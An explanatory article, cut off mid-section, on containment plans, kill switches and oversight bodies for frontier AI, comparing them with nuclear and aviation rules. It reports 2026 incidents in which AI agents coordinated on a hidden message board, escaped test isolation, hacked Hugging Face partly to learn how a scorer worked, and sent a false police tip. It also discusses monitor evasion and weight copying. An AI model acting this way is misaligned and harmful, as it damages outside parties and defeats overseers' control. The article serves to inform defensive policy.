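# Containment plans and oversight bodies for high-risk AI, compared with nuclear and aviation regulation

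## What can go wrong, and who would have to act

A containment plan is a prepared procedure for isolating, restricting or shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts outside its permitted bounds. It names who carries it out and which events trigger it. An oversight body is a public or private institution with a standing duty to check the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Both subjects were fairly theoretical until July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's servers during an internal test, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

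### Models, agents and the three stages

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That boundary keeps moving, so laws and proposals define frontier models by computing power, spending or test scores. A developer stores the model as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Switching off one machine therefore does not stop a copy on another machine.

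On its own, a model only produces output such as text. A developer turns it into an AI agent by adding software that connects it to files, accounts and tools, so that it can act over many steps. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* gives as examples searching maintenance records, preparing an order and changing a setting. The connecting software, known as a harness, determines which actions the agent can take, so telling an agent to stop does little if it can still use its tools.

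Harm can start during training, during internal use or after release. Training means adjusting the model's weights until it does well. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model works on tasks as an agent, a grader scores the results, and behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. The agent has tools during training, so it can cause harm before the model is released. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows agents getting onto the internet without permission in May 2026, while the company was training research models that it never planned to release.

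Internal use covers whatever a company does with a model on its own premises, from safety tests to research. Safeguards can be weaker there than in the company's products. OpenAI reduced them for its July tests to measure the most its models could do, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reports that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Internal use other than testing is also risky. The Foretellix CTO Blog's *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* discusses a separate OpenAI report, dated July 20, on a research model that misbehaved during internal use.

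A developer that releases a model through its own servers can still cut customers off, but one that publishes the weights cannot take them back, and outsiders can then alter and run the model without anyone monitoring its use. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach abilities comparable to those its own agents showed in July. A safety rule that applied only at release would not have covered most of what happened that month, because the main model involved was never going to be released.

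### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In early July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, where an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

There had been signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 4 heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a route it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response either did not know about the improvised message board or did not understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several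 warning signs and failed to act on them.

By July 8 the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on it, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, began on July 11, and about 700 of the agents took part.

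Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring system flagged. Its staff closed the entry point and revoked the affected credentials, and the company told law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the intrusion but not whose they were, and the disclosure refers throughout to an "attacker".

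OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, three days after that announcement and eight days after the attack began. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of the link when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told Hugging Face had already done so.

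OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to its researchers. It also delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. In late September, it widened the pause to the training of its most advanced models. According to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, OpenAI announced this a day after disclosing that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. An OpenAI spokesperson said the pause would last until stronger safeguards were in place, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*.

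Two reports came out on August 26. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own is 37 pages long and the other, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, is 91. OpenAI invited the three researchers, let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and kept the right to remove non-public information. They spent six days on the premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to give much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

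OpenAI first said that the models broke in to get test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, investigating from outside the company, concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the adequacy of its safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary under the same title. The report is therefore good evidence of what agents did in one week of July, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The investigators also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's goodwill to get access is in the same position.

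### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta disclosed one such case in August and Google disclosed three in September. Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists these and several more, including a false tip about a homicide that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by October 16, most of them from May or June.

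Totals across companies are less reliable. A founder of the security firm Mitiga, writing about guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, put the number of cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October at roughly 30, about half of which reached an outside party. The founder's own tally, which includes cases that others documented, is over 80. The Free Press Journal relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that tens of thousands of episodes are under review. These include anything an independent evaluator would find problematic, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. About 30 is the most usable figure for what companies have admitted, but it is surely too low as a count of what happened, because many cases came to light only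 months later.

### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

Who can end an event like this depends on what kind of event it is. In misuse, a person directs the system towards harm, and that person can be arrested or at least have their account closed. In an ordinary malfunction, the system gives wrong answers or breaks down, and the operator can switch it off and call in the people who maintain it. Loss of control is harder to end because nobody is directing the system towards the harm, and the system may not comply with an order to stop. The orders have to go to the people who control the machines, network connections and credentials, some of whom work for other companies. In July, that meant OpenAI for the running agents, Hugging Face for its own servers, and the owners of four accounts on other services that the agents had used.

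*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. A break-in at one company may not meet that definition. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less economic damage than US agencies associate with a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. On the public evidence, the July incident looks like a deviation, although neither company has given a figure for the damage.

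On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling smaller events, which they call control incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells them to use that name for AI in general. The term does not imply superhuman ability. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits their operator set, and a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but foreseeably could have. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target, a control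 incident originates in the AI system.

The agencies count an action as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed". If an agent follows instructions that an outsider planted in a web page, they treat the action as instructed, so it does not qualify. Separating misuse from control incidents in this way helps a developer work out what is wrong with its model. The Mitiga founder objects that it does little for the victims, for whom both are intrusions. The objection seems right about the first hours of an incident. Hugging Face could not tell whether it was dealing with a criminal or a runaway test, and it called the police, which is the sensible response to misuse. The people who could have stopped the agents at their source were at OpenAI, and they did not yet know that they needed to.

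Critics of the companies raise a different doubt. They say that many of these events are plain security lapses and that talk of runaway AI flatters the companies. They have a point in several cases. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet, while OpenAI's agents got around existing restrictions. Adding a missing restriction is a different repair from fixing one that failed. But the difference matters little to the person who has to stop the agent, since in either case it is acting on a stranger's computers and its operator has not noticed.

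### The plan and the body

A containment plan sets out what to do. With one, the OpenAI team that saw the messages in May would have known whom to inform, and the security staff would have known on July 5 what they had to rule out before the tests could resume. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. A year before the incident, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds anywhere for when a loss-of-control event should trigger an emergency response.

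An oversight body makes sure someone carries out the containment plan. The ten federal practices resemble an outline of such a plan, but they are voluntary, so a developer can ignore them. METR and Redwood examined a real incident in depth, but they did so by invitation and had no standing duty to return. Proposals for a body with such a duty differ over whether it should be public or private. Without one, the company that wrote the plan also judges whether it followed the plan, while its most valuable training runs are stopped. The body also needs plans to check, because otherwise it could order a shutdown that nobody at the company had ever practised.

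Two US agencies have done this kind of work for decades in other dangerous industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants, and regulates nuclear waste and the nuclear materials used in medicine, industry and research. Congress created it in 1974, and in January 1975 it took over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, airlines, pilots and mechanics, and runs the country's air traffic control. Congress founded it in 1958 as the Federal Aviation Agency, and it took its present name in 1967, when it became part of the new Department of Transportation.

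## Preparing the plan's triggers, severity levels and chain of command

A containment plan mostly sets out which events trigger it, how serious each one is, who may stop the work, and who does so if that person is unavailable. People make these decisions badly in a hurry, but a developer can make all of them in advance. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, told a NIST workshop in May that companies should draw up a decision tree before an incident, covering what they can isolate without breaking their own services and the consequences of doing nothing.

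### The federal practices on preparation and detection

The closest thing to official guidance on these decisions is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they think it may also help companies that only use such agents. CISA singles out unreleased agents running with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI's July tests fit that description closely. The document is voluntary, but the lawyers who summarised it for National Law Review expect it to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give it some force in contracts and lawsuits.

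The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The first four cover preparation and detection, so a developer has to carry them out before an incident.

Practice 1 covers technical limits. Each agent should get only the access its task requires, on machines that the developer discards afterwards, and agents should be able to communicate with each other only through intended channels. If an agent needs a network connection, the developer should route it through a monitored gateway and, where possible, allow only a short list of approved addresses. The agencies ask developers to find and close off the ways an agent could persist after its task ends, especially routes for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. They also want the agent's instructions to state the task's scope and restrictions plainly.

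One item in Practice 1 goes further than ordinary security advice: it says developers should design their controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". On that assumption, developers should have planned for misconfigured test environments, which Google, Meta and Anthropic gave as the explanation for their incidents. The same practice calls for a written control policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, software to enforce it automatically, and a quick way to block or terminate agents. Developers should have both people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them. Given how the July tests went, it is sensible that they should use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm a critical system.

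Under Practice 2, the agencies ask each developer to define indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, run drills, bring in independent auditors, and open a channel for outsiders to report trouble. Such a channel would help a victim who could identify the developer, but it would have been of limited use to Hugging Face in July, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents were in its servers. The developer should also do a structured risk assessment before a training run, test or release, and go ahead only if senior leadership is satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs.

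Practices 3 and 4 cover monitoring. The developer first has to define what each agent may do, so that monitors have a standard to compare its behaviour with. The developer should then monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, including the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The agencies recommend canaries, which are decoys that no agent should touch, to reveal agents that go outside their bounds. They also want developers to have people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors, to deny agents access to monitoring processes and logs, and to treat a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor.

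The Mitiga founder objects in TechRadar that the four monitoring layers leave out the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Those systems keep their own logs, which the agent does not write. This is a good objection, and a developer can meet it with fairly little effort by adding account activity to its list of indicators. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a related worry among participants at NIST's May workshop that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it can use many connected services at once.

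### Hard cases for the definitions

The federal definition of a control incident is broad. It covers an agent's breach of any explicit or implicit limit, even if the action involves no hacking and affects no one outside the company. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments, all without authorisation.

Suppose an agent comparing suppliers for a business opens a web page containing hidden instructions to email the customer list to a stranger, and it sends the list. The agencies don't count this prompt injection as a control incident, because they consider the action instructed. For the same reason, they don't count misbehavior by a model that somebody deliberately built to misbehave.

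The engineer on duty sees only an agent sending customer data to an unknown address, and finding the hidden text might take hours. If the plan permits a stop only for a control incident, the engineer has to establish the cause before stopping the agent. The agent might also collect files that the hidden text never mentioned, and that part of the episode would plainly be uninstructed. A plan can avoid this problem by basing its triggers on what the agent does and leaving the cause to the investigators. The federal definitions do not prevent a developer from doing this.

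Security testing raises a second difficulty, because an agent that is told to attack simulated targets and attacks a real company has in one sense followed its instructions. According to the Mitiga founder, Anthropic's models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, and the agencies judge an agent's actions against the scope that the operator intended. Such cases therefore probably count as control incidents, but a developer could argue otherwise, so its plan should state that they count.

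The definition also requires the agent's actions to be "significant", which is harder to define. In the case OpenAI staff noticed in late May, reaching the internet without permission looks like a control incident even if it hurt nobody, but someone who thought the messages trivial could have called it a near-miss or filed it as a bug. The agencies set no threshold, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. For now each developer decides what is significant, which could make it hard for an oversight body to compare developers' records later.

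### Ways of grading severity

The missing emergency threshold that Somani and colleagues reported in July 2025 was part of a wider disagreement between governments and developers about which warning signs mattered and which abilities could lead to a loss of control. Developers' published safety frameworks also had no consistent approach to escalation. The researchers asked developers to write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly. Ten months later, participants at the NIST workshop were still asking for consistent terms for classifying incidents.

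Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a warning method from the intelligence community. They name seven indicators, including deception, acquiring resources without permission, and resisting shutdown, and then grade the evidence that these are occurring. Their scale for the Institute for Security and Technology has five warning levels above a baseline of zero:

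- **Level 1:** the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more indicators coincide in one case, an AI system strategically conceals what it is doing, or measurable harm occurs.
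- **Level 5:** controls have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale.

The Hugging Face break-in has no clear level on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which points to Level 1, but an outside company had to clean up a real intrusion, and harm belongs to Level 4. The scale is hard to apply to a single incident because it was designed to track how evidence accumulates across the whole field. That makes it useful to a government deciding how worried to be this year, but it would give a duty officer little help during an incident, particularly as the levels come with no prescribed actions.

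Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, grades incidents by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict to contain them. Class 0 incidents require restricting at most a single data centre and include cases that the developer can stop without help. In Class 1, authorities would have to interrupt important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 requires a widespread emergency shutdown that could include electric power. Gruetzemacher accepts that this shutdown would itself cause catastrophic damage and reserves it for cases where the alternative is worse.

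He also separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs installed in advance and quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against an AI system that works to defeat its controllers, he recommends deliberate steps, each authorised at a higher level than the last and kept in place until the threat is verified to be gone. Matching the level of authority to how drastic the step is is a valuable idea that a developer can use at any scale. The accidental-adversarial split is less practical in the first hour, since METR and Redwood needed six days and many transcripts to work out what the July agents were trying to do. Gruetzemacher is also writing about catastrophes, so nearly everything companies have disclosed in 2026 would fall in Class 0 or below. A developer needs several grades within that class.

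The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every nuclear plant to use four emergency classes, which took their present form after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are specific readings or events that put it in a given class. For example, industry guidance endorsed by the NRC uses one measurement of the electricity supply to a plant's safety equipment in all four classes.

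| Emergency class | What it means | Example: power to safety equipment | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be slipping | All off-site power out for 15 minutes | Inform authorities, call in extra staff if needed |
| Alert | Safety has or may have dropped substantially | Only one power source left for 15 minutes | Staff the on-site technical support centre |
| Site area emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will | All power out for 15 minutes | Staff the emergency operations facility, send monitoring teams off the site |
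| General emergency | Core damage is happening or imminent, and containment may fail | Prolonged loss of all power | Recommend that authorities evacuate or shelter the public |

Operators must be able to declare the emergency within 15 minutes of the readings becoming available, and must then notify state and local authorities within another 15. They don't have to know why the power failed, because the emergency class is the same whether the cause was a storm or sabotage. The plan already lists the actions a site area emergency requires, so nobody has to debate them.

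AI developers can't copy the table directly. Nuclear engineers know roughly how long a reactor can go without cooling, but nobody has a comparable figure for how long an agent can run unobserved before it does serious damage, and no instrument measures control. But some facts about agents are nearly as easy to check as a voltage, such as whether an agent has touched a canary, whether a monitor is running, whether a copy of the weights is in approved storage, and whether an agent has stopped when ordered. A developer could build a workable set of levels from facts like these.

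### A worked example

Brackwater AI is a fictional developer that runs several thousand agents at a time in training and testing. Its plan fits on one page. The severity levels and deadlines are illustrative, and no regulator has approved them.

| Indicator | Level | Who decides | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor goes silent, or an agent keeps trying addresses off its approved list | 1 | Duty engineer | 15 minutes | Pause that run and find out why |
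| An agent touches a canary, or agents exchange messages outside intended channels | 2 | Duty safety officer | 15 minutes | Stop the run, pause similar runs, preserve the logs |
| An agent reaches an outsider's system, or holds credentials nobody gave it | 3 | Incident commander | 15 minutes | Stop every agent using that model, revoke the credentials, contact the outsider |
| Weights appear outside approved storage, or agents continue after a stop order | 4 | Automatic cut-off, which the incident commander reviews | Immediate | Disconnect the cluster, alert the hosting company and government contacts |

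The deadline is counted from when the reading appears on Brackwater's screens, whether or not anyone has understood it. If no one has decided by the deadline, the action goes ahead. Gruetzemacher argues for the same principle in circuit-breakers, so that if the mechanism fails, the system ends up disconnected. When an event matches two rows, the higher level applies. The duty staff can raise a level on their own judgement but cannot lower one without the incident commander.

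If an agent opens a decoy password file at 3:10 on a Sunday morning, the event is Level 2, and the duty safety officer must stop the run or explain in writing why the alarm is false by 3:25. If the officer finds at 3:20 that the agent has also logged in to another company's server, the event becomes Level 3, and the incident commander has until 3:35 to act. Neither step requires anyone to establish whether planted text misled the agent or whether the event meets the federal definition of a control incident.

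OpenAI's late-May sighting would have been at least Level 2 on this table, and Level 3 if the agents had reached anyone else's system. A named person would have had to make a recorded decision weeks before the attack. This is easy to say in hindsight, and that person could still have made the wrong decision. The table also doesn't help with events that no monitor notices, because the 15-minute deadline has no effect until an alarm goes off. One of Anthropic's models sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the Mitiga founder notes that it went undetected for 72 days.

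False alarms are the main drawback. If a developer ran 30,000 agents and one in a thousand set off a false Level 1 alarm each day, the duty engineer would face 30 a day. People who get that many stop looking at them, or persuade someone to raise the threshold. So the lowest level should require little effort, as it does at a nuclear plant, where an unusual event mostly means making some calls and watching more closely. At Brackwater, Level 1 pauses a single run, and the company could sensibly automate that.

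### Authority, deputies and the power to stop

Choosing who decides is hard because the people with the most authority are rarely the ones monitoring the systems. In a scenario from FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, a security team detects an intruder using a stolen account. The analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the manager who can wants to hear more about the effect on operations, so the intruder keeps going.

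Nuclear rules require a plant to have an emergency coordinator on shift at all times, with the power to start emergency actions immediately and unilaterally, including recommending that the authorities protect the public. The shift manager normally fills this role at first, and the plan must set out a line of succession. The FAA similarly makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, so airline executives cannot overrule the pilot in an emergency, even to avoid an expensive diversion. The pilot may depart from the operating rules as far as the situation requires, and the FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

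Applied to AI, the principle means that stopping should be easier than starting. The federal practices allow risky work to start or resume only when senior leadership is satisfied, which is right, since a mistaken start can harm outsiders, while a mistaken stop mostly wastes the developer's computing time. So a junior person should be able to stop a run alone, but only a senior person should be able to restart it. This rule will not work if people think a mistaken stop could end their career. A frontier training run is expensive and many colleagues are waiting for it, so the plan should promise in writing that nobody will suffer for a stop made in good faith, and leadership should keep that promise the first time such a stop proves expensive.

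NIST workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This is the argument for making the response at Brackwater's top severity level automatic. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic cut-offs are generally unsuitable for shutting down national infrastructure, where a false alarm could be disastrous, but he recommends them within a single facility. Disconnecting one company's cluster by mistake is embarrassing and costly but usually reversible.

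Each role needs at least two trained deputies, because a plan that depends on one executive will eventually be needed when that executive can't be reached. Incidents can also happen outside working hours. The outage at OpenAI on July 4 fell on a Saturday and a public holiday, the attack on Hugging Face began the following Saturday, and OpenAI's own alert came on a Sunday, although there is no public evidence that thin weekend staffing slowed the response. The plan also needs a rule for when authority passes to a deputy. With a 15-minute deadline, five minutes without an answer would be reasonable. Deputies need working access to the controls as well, since they can't use their legal authority to stop a cluster if they don't have the password.

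### Drills

People usually practise with a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through a scenario without touching any equipment. CISA has run two on AI security with companies, and used the second to test a draft playbook for sharing information (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). In RAND's exercises, participants play a committee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions, and recommend a US response to an AI crisis.

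Tabletop exercises are good at revealing that two people each thought the other was in charge, but to test whether the stop button works, a developer has to run an unannounced drill on live systems, ideally on a weekend. Someone plants a false canary alert, makes the incident commander unreachable, and times each step until a real but unimportant run has stopped. The advice in FedScoop is to agree beforehand on what success means, record how long each decision took, and name someone to correct the cause of each delay. Without an agreed definition of success, one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects the intruder to be contained.

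US nuclear plants hold an emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. The NRC evaluates the plant's performance, the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the authorities', and the plant must correct any weaknesses they find. Frontier developers have no such examiner, so outsiders have to judge their preparation from what the companies choose to publish. Guidelight graded containment plans this way in August 2026 and gave them an average of 1.2 out of 5. Because Guidelight saw only public evidence, a low grade could mean that a developer has no plan or that it keeps a good one private. An outside examiner could find out which in an afternoon by watching one unannounced drill.

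## Stopping the system, step by step

An agent needs model output, account credentials, network connections, a data center and electricity to keep running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the ways of cutting these off in a sequence of six steps. The steps and actors in this table come from the paper, and the other columns follow from what each step does to the machines.

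| Rung | Who acts | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Developer, or the company using the model | Nothing by itself | Everything | Little, apart from false alarms |
| 2. Cutting credentials and network access | Developer, cloud provider | Use of known accounts and connections | The model, and any access nobody knows about | Other work that shares those accounts |
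| 3. Stopping the model | Developer | New output from the developer's own copies | Copies elsewhere, and programs the agent has already started | Every customer, if the stop covers the whole model |
| 4. Closing the facility | Data centre operator | The machines in one building | Copies in other buildings | Other tenants |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, owner of a shared data centre | Traffic in and out | The machines themselves | Everyone on the same connections |
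| 6. Cutting the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Machines without backup power | Machines with backup power, and copies elsewhere | Other tenants, and possibly the local grid |

The steps are listed from most targeted to least, but that isn't always the right order to use them in. A developer that finds its agent on someone else's server should revoke the agent's credentials and stop the model at the same time, because the agent could keep acting if the developer did only one. The last three steps are for when the developer can't or won't act.

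### Watching the agent and cutting its access

None of the other steps will happen until somebody notices a problem. Colgan and colleagues expect monitoring to fail when the AI system conceals what it is doing or when no one is watching carefully enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports gaps of the second kind. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it thought riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of models above a set capability. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored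 work uses. That is a large amount for a system that finds nothing on most days, and a developer short of money or chips will be tempted to monitor only a sample.

Monitors also break. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, Practice 6 of the federal *Key Practices* calls for developers to have shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, as well as unintended activity and failed controls. Brackwater's plan, for example, pauses a run whenever its monitor stops reporting. Researchers will resent losing hours of work, since the cause is usually a software fault. But an agent that had disabled its monitor would produce the same blank screen, and the duty engineer can't tell the two apart in a few minutes.

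A major advantage of cutting credentials is that the victim can do it, as Hugging Face did in July. However, the model keeps running, and the agent can look for another way in. Revocation also fails if the agent holds passwords or access tokens that no human knows about, and Colgan and colleagues point out that agents have already acquired some. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop named credential revocation as one of the areas that need more work.

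The Mitiga founder recommends in TechRadar that every agent have its own narrow, short-lived credential. The owner can then cancel it without disrupting anyone else, and it soon expires if the owner forgets to cancel it. If an agent shares an account with a hospital's billing software, for example, revoking the account also stops the billing.

### Stopping the model

OpenAI announced a system for this step, called Control Room, on November 9, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, each research job gets an identification number. The job sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs model output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers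 write their own experiment code and change it constantly, so a stop button in that code might not work, and because the company has far fewer engines to maintain.

OpenAI says the longest delay between a stop order and the last output is 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the engines rely on recently stored permissions to handle the volume of requests, and the company wants to reduce it to zero. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the engines refuse all research requests if Control Room itself fails. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* adds that this applies even when a saboteur caused the failure, and that OpenAI continuously searches for engines started without Control Room. That search matters because in July agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

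CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that after this kind of stop, the underlying research program may keep running without new output from the model. A program the agent launched earlier, such as one that copies files, could therefore continue, and the agent's passwords stay valid until someone revokes them.

Control rods halt a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three of them melted down because the tsunami had cut the power for cooling. An AI developer's plan likewise needs a list of what to check after the model has stopped.

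Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate ways of taking down the models behind its public services. No independent body has published a test of the system. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms. The 35-second figure is probably right for ordinary jobs, where it would be easy to check, but the system's performance against an agent with administrator access is much less certain.

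### Time to detect, decide and execute

The 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. Staff received an alert within 15 minutes, according to Clubic. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people confused about whether to stop it themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run was stopped manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

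OpenAI had already announced in August that its most serious alerts would page the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because it requires the teams to pause when they are unsure. If the September alert was in this most serious category, the staff took five times as long as the rule allowed. Control Room fixes the mechanism that failed that day, but people can still hesitate to stop the system.

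If 700 agents, the number in the July attack, each took one action every 10 seconds, together they would take 70 actions a second. The 10-second interval is an assumption, because nobody has published the real rate.

| Stage | Time | Actions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting, as fast as in September | 15 minutes | 63,000 |
| Deciding, at OpenAI's 30-minute limit | 30 minutes | 126,000 |
| Executing, at Control Room's maximum | 35 seconds | 2,450 |
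| Deciding and executing, as slowly as in September | 2.5 hours | 630,000 |

A different rate would change every number in the last column but not the proportions. The system can take about 51 times as many actions during the half-hour of deciding as during the 35 seconds of executing. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would prevent 2,450 actions, while deciding ten minutes sooner would prevent 42,000. The count is only a rough guide to harm, because most of those actions might be harmless and a single one could send out the weights. It still shows that a developer should focus on deciding sooner, now that the switch itself is fast.

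An automatic stop is the obvious remedy for severe cases, and Brackwater uses one at its top severity level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and Clubic reports that the monitoring model can already stop some experiments without waiting for a human.

Being able to stop a system quickly is no use when detection takes months. According to the Mitiga founder, Google took about four months to confirm a break-in that one of its models carried out in May.

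### Copies and released weights

Stopping the model fails if copies of its weights are already running on machines that the developer doesn't control, because those copies need nothing further from the developer. If the agent has copied only its harness, which is small and can run almost anywhere, stopping the model disables the harness wherever it is, as long as it still depends on the developer's model.

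Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and they accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that moves faster than authorities can act. Such movement is more plausible for a harness or a small model than for a frontier model, which needs a lot of specialised hardware. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a stolen copy could run at many more sites than could have produced it, including smaller and less visible ones.

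A developer that publishes its weights gives up the third rung from the start. It can take down its own download page, and platforms such as Hugging Face can remove theirs, but people will still have the copies they've already downloaded. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model for their customers, which would hamper a large operation but not someone using a private server. Authorities would have to pursue owners one at a time, many of them abroad, so the most important decision is whether to publish the weights.

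### Closing the building, its connections and its power

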